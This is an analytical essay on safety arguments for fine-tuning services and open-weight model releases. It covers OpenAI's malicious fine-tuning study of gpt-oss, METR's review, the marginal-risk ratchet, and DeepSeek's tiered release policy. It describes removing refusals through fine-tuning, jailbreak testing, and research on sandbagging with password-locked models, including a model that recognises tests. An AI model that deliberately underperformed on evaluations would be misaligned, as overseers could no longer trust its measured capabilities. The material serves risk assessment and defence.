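Other companies still sell fine-tuning, including for OpenAI's models. Microsoft extended fine-tuning of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini for its current customers in February 2026, according to its blog post *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026). A safety case for those models has to cover Microsoft's controls as well as OpenAI's.

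Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* still documents fine-tuning for Google's closed Gemini models. Customers can request an automatic evaluation when training ends, but an optional evaluation can't serve as a safety gate. It is unclear which Gemini models are open to everyone. StreamingMeme's *Google Cloud opens supervised fine-tuning for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Pro* (2026), a news item from June, lists Gemini 3.5 Flash, 3.1 Flash-Lite and the 2.5 series. But in *Allowlist request*, a post on Google's developer forum, a customer who wanted to train 3.1 Flash-Lite could find only the 2.5 models and understood that access to the newer one was restricted. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* shows that Google also fine-tunes open-weight models for customers, including its own Gemma 4. The evidence for Amazon is thinner. Sawers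 reported in May 2026 that customers could still fine-tune Anthropic's Claude through Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted models, but didn't name the versions.

Thinking Machines offers a different arrangement with Tinker. InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes Tinker as a managed service for fine-tuning open-weight models, from small ones to a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters. Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* make customers responsible for their training data and allow them to download fine-tuned models and run them elsewhere. The company can test, monitor, repair or withdraw a customer's model while it stays on Tinker, but it can't do any of these things to a copy the customer has downloaded.

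Letting customers download their fine-tuned weights adds little risk if the original weights are already public, since anyone with suitable hardware could have trained a private copy. A closed model would lose the protection of the API if customers could download its fine-tuned weights. Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) also covers modified versions of the weights the company releases.

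## Arguing that an open-weight release is safe after worst-case fine-tuning

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up the controls that a fine-tuning API provider keeps. It can still argue that the release is safe, but the argument cannot rely on refusals. The developer must instead claim that even the most dangerous version anyone is likely to make from the model stays below a stated level of capability. Showing that users can strip out the refusals does not defeat this claim, because the evaluators strip them out themselves before testing.

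This is an inability argument about an altered model. Let a(θ) be the weights after an attacker has applied method a, S the altered model's score on tests of dangerous capability, and A_b the set of all methods that cost no more than b. The developer claims that

S(a(θ)) < τ for every method a in A_b

where τ is the threshold. Evaluators can try only some of these methods, so their best score is a lower limit on what a determined attacker could reach. The argument is convincing if they tried hard and still finished well below τ.

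Wallace and colleagues introduced malicious fine-tuning to make this argument for *gpt-oss* in 2025. They noted that developers of other recent open-weight models, including Google and Meta, had estimated possible harm from their models' refusal rates on unsafe requests, which describe only the released versions.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, tracks capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and self-improvement. In biology, a model reaches the framework's "High" level if it gives novices meaningful extra help that enables them to create a known biological threat. Wallace and colleagues studied biology and cybersecurity. They left out self-improvement because *gpt-oss* was not close to High in that category, and they thought a little more training was unlikely to change that.

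The imagined attacker has technical skill, strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialised data, and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but can't build a model as good as *gpt-oss* from scratch. The last condition is sensible because anyone who could build such a model would have little need for *gpt-oss*. The team played the attacker, using OpenAI's most effective internal training methods. It removed the larger *gpt-oss* model's refusals, then trained one version for biology, with access to a web browser, and another for hacking exercises.

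It compared these versions with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below High. For biology, it used a version of o3 without refusals, to represent what an attacker might get by jailbreaking a closed model. It also tested three open-weight models from Chinese developers (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) but did not fine-tune them.

| Biology test | What the model has to do | Fine-tuned *gpt-oss* compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
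|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Answer questions about know-how that is hard to find in print | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Find errors in laboratory protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Write long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | Lower | Within the margin of error of all three |
| TroubleshootingBench | Work out what went wrong in experiments that aren't described online | Lower | Significantly higher |

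On ProtocolQA, which tests the ability to debug protocols, the fine-tuned model still scored below the human baseline of 54%, the accuracy of an expert at the 80th percentile. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, helped run four further tests. On these, the fine-tuned versions did about as well as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. Letting several copies of the model vote on each answer did not improve the results.

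Fine-tuning changed much less in cybersecurity. The original model had never refused the cyber tests, so there were no refusals to remove. On professional-level exercises, in which the model must break into a practice system to find hidden text, the score rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In five simulated networks that require a chain of steps, every model scored zero without hints. Most failures came from poor time management, trouble with tools or giving up on a promising approach, rather than from a lack of security knowledge.

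A single-attempt score also understates the model's value to attackers who can keep trying. Wallace and colleagues estimated that *gpt-oss* would solve 75% of the professional exercises if given 367 attempts at each. They consider that many attempts feasible for someone privately searching public code for security holes, but think it would deter anyone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

OpenAI concluded that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability but would not significantly advance what was already available. The study contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

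### METR's review and the unpublished threshold

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed the method before the release. OpenAI asked for recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not consider whether publishing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI to approve the published review. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to an unpublished draft, but it states that its conclusions did not change.

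METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI says it adopted nine of them, though the figures in METR's summary add up to eight. One recommendation led OpenAI to correct a version of ProtocolQA that had overstated performance and to rerun every model on it. ProtocolQA mattered more than the other tests because it was the only one of four biology evaluations on which o3, which METR describes as close to the High threshold, had not beaten the expert baseline.

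METR considers five of the six urgent recommendations implemented. The sixth was to have clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them or the reasoning behind them.

The published argument therefore leaves out τ. An outsider can check that the fine-tuned *gpt-oss* does roughly as well as o3 or worse, but has to take OpenAI's word that o3 is below High. The margin may also be small. If o3 was close to the threshold, so was the fine-tuned *gpt-oss*, which matched it on SecureBio's tests and beat it by a point on another. By then OpenAI was already treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. A few more points on the right test could matter, but outsiders can't tell how many.

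OpenAI says it decides such questions holistically, weighing test results alongside threat models and available safeguards. This is reasonable for a decision about a whole product, but an open-weight release has few safeguards left to weigh, so the safety argument has to depend mostly on the capability threshold. METR suggests a practical compromise: developers update their thresholds regularly and show them to the public or to outside reviewers before running the evaluations that use them.

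### Stronger attackers and later methods

OpenAI did not ask METR to consider attackers with more resources than the study assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and publishes the result. Even if the start-up intends no harm, people who do could use its work, so the safety case should assume a budget large enough to cover such projects.

An attacker with a larger budget might also use a different kind of training. Wallace and colleagues mostly used reinforcement learning, and they acknowledge that further training on ordinary text, including the hazardous documents OpenAI had filtered out, might increase the model's capabilities further. They took their comparison with o4-mini as a hint that such gains wouldn't come quickly, but it is too weak to rule them out.

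Attackers' methods will also improve while the published weights stay the same. Wallace and colleagues cite studies in which performance improved when software tracked a model's progress and divided work among several copies, but their own software was simpler. Better software might well fix the failures they saw in the hacking exercises, such as losing track of time and abandoning good ideas. So the low cyber scores are good evidence about 2025 but weaker evidence about later years.

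A developer can allow for this by requiring

S_MFT + g(T) < τ

where S_MFT is the best score the evaluators obtained and g(T) is the most that new methods could plausibly add over T years. Suppose, with invented figures, that the threshold is 70, the evaluators reached 58, and new methods add up to 5 points a year. The claim then holds for 2.4 years, although the weights will be available for longer. By the end of that time, attackers may prefer newer and stronger open models. This would make the old release matter less, but only because other developers had published something more dangerous.

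The study also did not give the rival open-weight models the same training, a limitation that mostly makes its comparison more cautious. Let g be the score of *gpt-oss* after malicious fine-tuning, and let r and r* be a rival's scores before and after the same fine-tuning. The study reports g − r, while the fair comparison is g − r*. If that fine-tuning would have raised the rival's score, r* is greater than r, so the study overstated how much *gpt-oss* adds. Wallace and colleagues make the same point, and expect most differences in set-up to favour their own model.

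The comparison could still be too optimistic if *gpt-oss* responds better than its rivals to untried methods. It also does not show how dangerous the rivals would have been after fine-tuning, which matters if they are the standard for judging a new release.

### Fine-tuning to expose hidden capabilities

Fine-tuning is useful in evaluations even when no user will get access to the weights. A model may score badly because it can't do a task, because it refuses, or because it is doing worse than it can. In the last case, it may have recognised the test and answered badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. An evaluator who can only write prompts will often struggle to tell these causes apart.

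In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) tested whether fine-tuning can recover a model's hidden abilities, using models whose abilities they already knew. They trained each model to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without using the password. A few high-quality demonstrations of the task were often enough to recover it fully. Fine-tuning on one task could also unlock abilities in other tasks, even ones with different passwords. Reinforcement learning often worked too when they could score the model's attempts but had no demonstrations.

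These experiments support using malicious fine-tuning in a safety case, since they show that it can reveal abilities a model gives no sign of having. But the researchers had used fine-tuning to make the models hide these abilities, and hiding that develops during original training may be harder to undo. Also, if a model's hidden ability exceeds that of the people testing it, they can't provide good demonstrations for fine-tuning.

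In OpenAI's study, the biology result depends on reinforcement learning, which can strengthen only what a model already does occasionally. For cybersecurity, the team also trained *gpt-oss* on successful solutions produced by another OpenAI model, again without improvement. The evidence of inability is therefore more varied for cybersecurity, although the simulated networks were too hard to distinguish a weak model from a moderately capable one.

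Whether fine-tuning uncovered an existing ability or taught a new one matters less when assessing an open-weight release than when assessing unlearning. Attackers can do either, so the safety case has to cover both.

### Small added risk over existing models

Even if the fine-tuned model is somewhat dangerous, a developer may make the marginal-risk argument that the release makes little difference because attackers can already download something about as good. Wallace and colleagues explain that OpenAI gave this argument more weight for *gpt-oss* than for earlier releases because the company would have no meaningful way to intervene afterwards.

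The reasoning is sound for a model clearly weaker than the best open one. Withholding it would prevent hardly any harm and deprive honest users of its benefits. But capability scores alone aren't enough to judge whether a release is safe. Thinking Machines accepts that failing to advance the frontier of dangerous capability is "important but not sufficient", and also considers whether a new model makes harmful capabilities easier to use. Two models with the same score may differ in whether they can read images or run on an ordinary computer, and many more people could use the more convenient one.

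A more serious difficulty appears when many developers use the argument in turn. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open releases could gradually push capabilities to High or beyond without any one of them making a clear jump. If each release may exceed the best existing open model by up to δ points, then after n releases the capability c can reach

c₀ + nδ

where c₀ is the starting level. Start at 50, allow 3 points per release, and set the dangerous level at 70. The seventh release can reach 71, although its developer can truthfully say that it added only 3 points. This is the ratchet objection, so called because each release raises the baseline for the next and no later decision can lower it.

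Noisy tests make the ratchet harder to notice. Some of OpenAI's results had margins of error several points wide, so a developer could mistake a real gain of 3 points for no change.

The marginal-risk argument is much stronger when a comparable model is already public than when a developer predicts that a competitor will soon publish one. Developers sometimes use that prediction to argue that restraint is pointless. It may be correct, but the competitor may be making the same prediction about them. The argument is weakest for the developer with the best open model, because its release sets the baseline for others. Only an absolute threshold can effectively constrain that developer, which is why Wallace and colleagues want developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk when releasing open models.

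### Defence, staged release and resilience

Open models also help people who defend computer systems. Thinking Machines notes that defenders could use a capable model to find and repair security holes before criminals do, but that criminals could use the same model to attack large numbers of unpatched systems. It considers the net effect uncertain and sees similar trade-offs in chemistry and biology. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, also defends openness partly by arguing that it strengthens society's defences, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*.

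A safety case should count only the benefits that depend on publishing the weights. Many defenders could do the same work through a monitored API, where the provider can still close an account. Others do need the weights, for instance because they are not allowed to send confidential code to another company. A developer who relies on defensive benefits should estimate how many defenders need the weights and whether private licences would serve them equally well.

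Timing matters at least as much. Suppose that defenders start using a closed model L months before an equally capable open one appears, and that they repair half of the remaining weaknesses every h months. The share still open to attack on the day of release is

2^(−L/h)

If h is three months, a one-month lead leaves 79% of the weaknesses unrepaired and a six-month lead leaves 25%. The results are much less encouraging for biology, where the repair may be a new vaccine or better ventilation in public buildings. If h is three years, a six-month lead still leaves 89% unrepaired. These figures are invented, but they show why an argument that works for software may not apply to disease.

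At least one developer has given defenders such a lead. In *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, Ding and Anderson report that Z.AI carried out security reviews and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 in August 2026.

Thinking Machines would make this part of a staged release. The developer might begin with a monitored API, hosted fine-tuning or access for vetted defenders, and widen access only when the evidence supports it. The company acknowledges that people can build defences only by working with capable models, but that every expansion of access also admits more potential misusers.

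Low misuse in the early stages of a release is weak evidence of how people will use a private copy that they have fine-tuned to remove refusals, because customers of a monitored service know that the provider can see what they do and shut them out. Hosted fine-tuning is more informative because the provider can measure how far ordinary customers' training changes the model. Even so, the developer should do its own worst-case fine-tuning before the final stage, because it can't undo the release.

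The broadest of these arguments is that society is resilient enough to withstand misuse. Wallace and colleagues expect that if progress continues at a similar pace, even small open models may reach High capability, and they call for investment in defences against biological and digital threats. A developer can't count such investment as a safeguard until it has been made. To claim resilience, the developer needs evidence about particular defences, such as how quickly hospitals install security updates, and those defences are mostly outside its control.

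### The dispute over open weights in 2026

The technical argument is now part of a wider disagreement about who should have powerful models. Thinking Machines defends openness on both technical and political grounds. It argues that without strong open models, the skill to train and deploy AI may become concentrated in a few companies, leaving everyone else less able to understand or govern the technology. Open weights also let outsiders inspect and revise the assumptions a developer has built into a model.

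Critics of unrestricted release don't necessarily want every model closed. CFG's policy report *Beyond the binary* proposes tiers of release based on risk assessment and demonstrated safety rather than ideology, precedent or commercial pressure. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* accepts that DeepSeek's V3.2 was probably not capable enough to be dangerous, but argues that developers need to notice when a model crosses a dangerous threshold before they publish it, since its guardrails won't hold afterwards. Thinking Machines, on the other side of the debate, also rejects indiscriminate release, so much of the remaining disagreement is about how strong the evidence has to be and who should have to produce it.

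Evidence of actual harm doesn't settle the dispute. Transformer could point to few concrete cases of serious harm from DeepSeek's models. Ding and Anderson later reported that the security company CrowdStrike had found hackers using a DeepSeek model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries. This shows that attackers find open models useful, but it doesn't show how much less they would have achieved with other tools, which a marginal-risk argument needs to establish.

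Companies have commercial reasons to argue both for and against restricting open weights. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic now compete with cheaper models that customers can run themselves. Restrictions would help the closed developers, while Thinking Machines has the opposite interest because it sells a service for customising open models. These interests don't make either side's arguments wrong, but they are a reason to prefer published tests to assurances.

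Webster also notes that observers had expected the Chinese government to force developers to close their models since early 2025, yet the open releases continued. By autumn, however, China's Ministry of Commerce had proposed an export ban on AI tools able to attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets, and Alibaba had launched its newest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights, according to Ding and Anderson. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, would become strong enough to do real harm. If he is right, fewer developers of the best open models will be able to argue that a release is safe simply because the model lacks dangerous abilities.

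### Whether developers test altered versions

At least one other company, Thinking Machines, has followed the precedent set by OpenAI's 2025 study. It assessed its two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, through internal tests, tests by four outside organisations, and a fine-tuning study designed to bring out the models' worst-case capabilities. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous knowledge of weapons and hacking, Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage, and two other firms covered general misuse and the treatment of vulnerable users. Thinking Machines concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. The assessment therefore covers altered versions of the models, but its conclusion is about marginal risk and is subject to the ratchet problem.

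On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a summary of its own policy. Yicai Global reports that the policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and sorts unreleased models into three tiers.

| Tier | Capability in the relevant field | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight models | Pass the applicable safety assessment |
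| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight models, but below the frontier models available only through controlled services | Analyse the risk against red lines, apply mitigations and obtain approval from an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the frontier models | Also show a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and the red lines, and record it internally |

The committee has at least seven members from across the company and may invite outside experts. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can postpone the release, choose another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026). Removing the capability would require another test, because fine-tuning can often restore it.

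刘 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that DeepSeek must test every model intended for open release without the guardrails it runs on its own servers. IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* mentions this requirement only for L2, where DeepSeek must also consider releasing the model in stages. Either version improves on testing the hosted product, because those guardrails don't come with the weights.

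A model tested without external guardrails still has its trained refusals, as the released *gpt-oss* did, so this is not the same as testing an altered model. None of these accounts of DeepSeek's policy mentions tests of fine-tuned versions. Unless the evaluators also remove the refusals, they could mistake refusal for inability and put the model in too low a tier.

A model's tier also depends on what other developers have released, so the same model could drop from L3 to L2 and then to L1 as competing models improve, without becoming any safer. The red lines may provide a fixed limit for the upper tiers. At L1, the safety argument depends entirely on how demanding the "applicable safety assessment" is. DeepSeek records the safety margin for L3 internally, so outsiders face the same difficulty that METR had with OpenAI's thresholds.

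DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) but had no say in its design or findings. The assessment placed the model's dangerous capabilities below those of the best open-weight models in all five areas tested, which would correspond to L1 under the later policy. Yet the model exceeded human baselines on some biology tests and might make certain dual-use laboratory tasks easier, so it still deserves a careful look.

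Concordia AI tested V4 Pro with and without guardrails, and found that determined jailbreaking reduced its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails improved its robustness by 18 to 47 points, depending on the type of risk. All the testing went through an API, which doesn't let testers alter the weights, so the results cover jailbreaks but not fine-tuning. Concordia AI also found frequent signs that the model recognised some well-known tests as tests, and advises caution in interpreting those results. The password-locked experiments suggest a further check, which is to fine-tune a copy on good demonstrations and see whether its capability scores rise.

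Other Chinese developers have tried to make the models themselves less dangerous. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it, and that Moonshot took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. This is a sensible aim, but as with unlearning, a low cyber score on the released version would not be enough to show that the model is safe. The developers would also need to show that the score stays low after someone trains the model on security exercises.

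European rules come closer to calling for this kind of evidence. The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet their obligations under the AI Act. Its chapter on models with systemic risk calls for safeguards that are sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks, taking into account how the developer releases the model. Under the same chapter, evaluators should draw out a model's capabilities as well as realistic misusers could, for example by fine-tuning it. A refusal rate measured on the released weights would be weak evidence on either point. The developer still has to decide which misusers are realistic, and assuming they have $1,000 rather than several million could reverse the conclusion about the same model.
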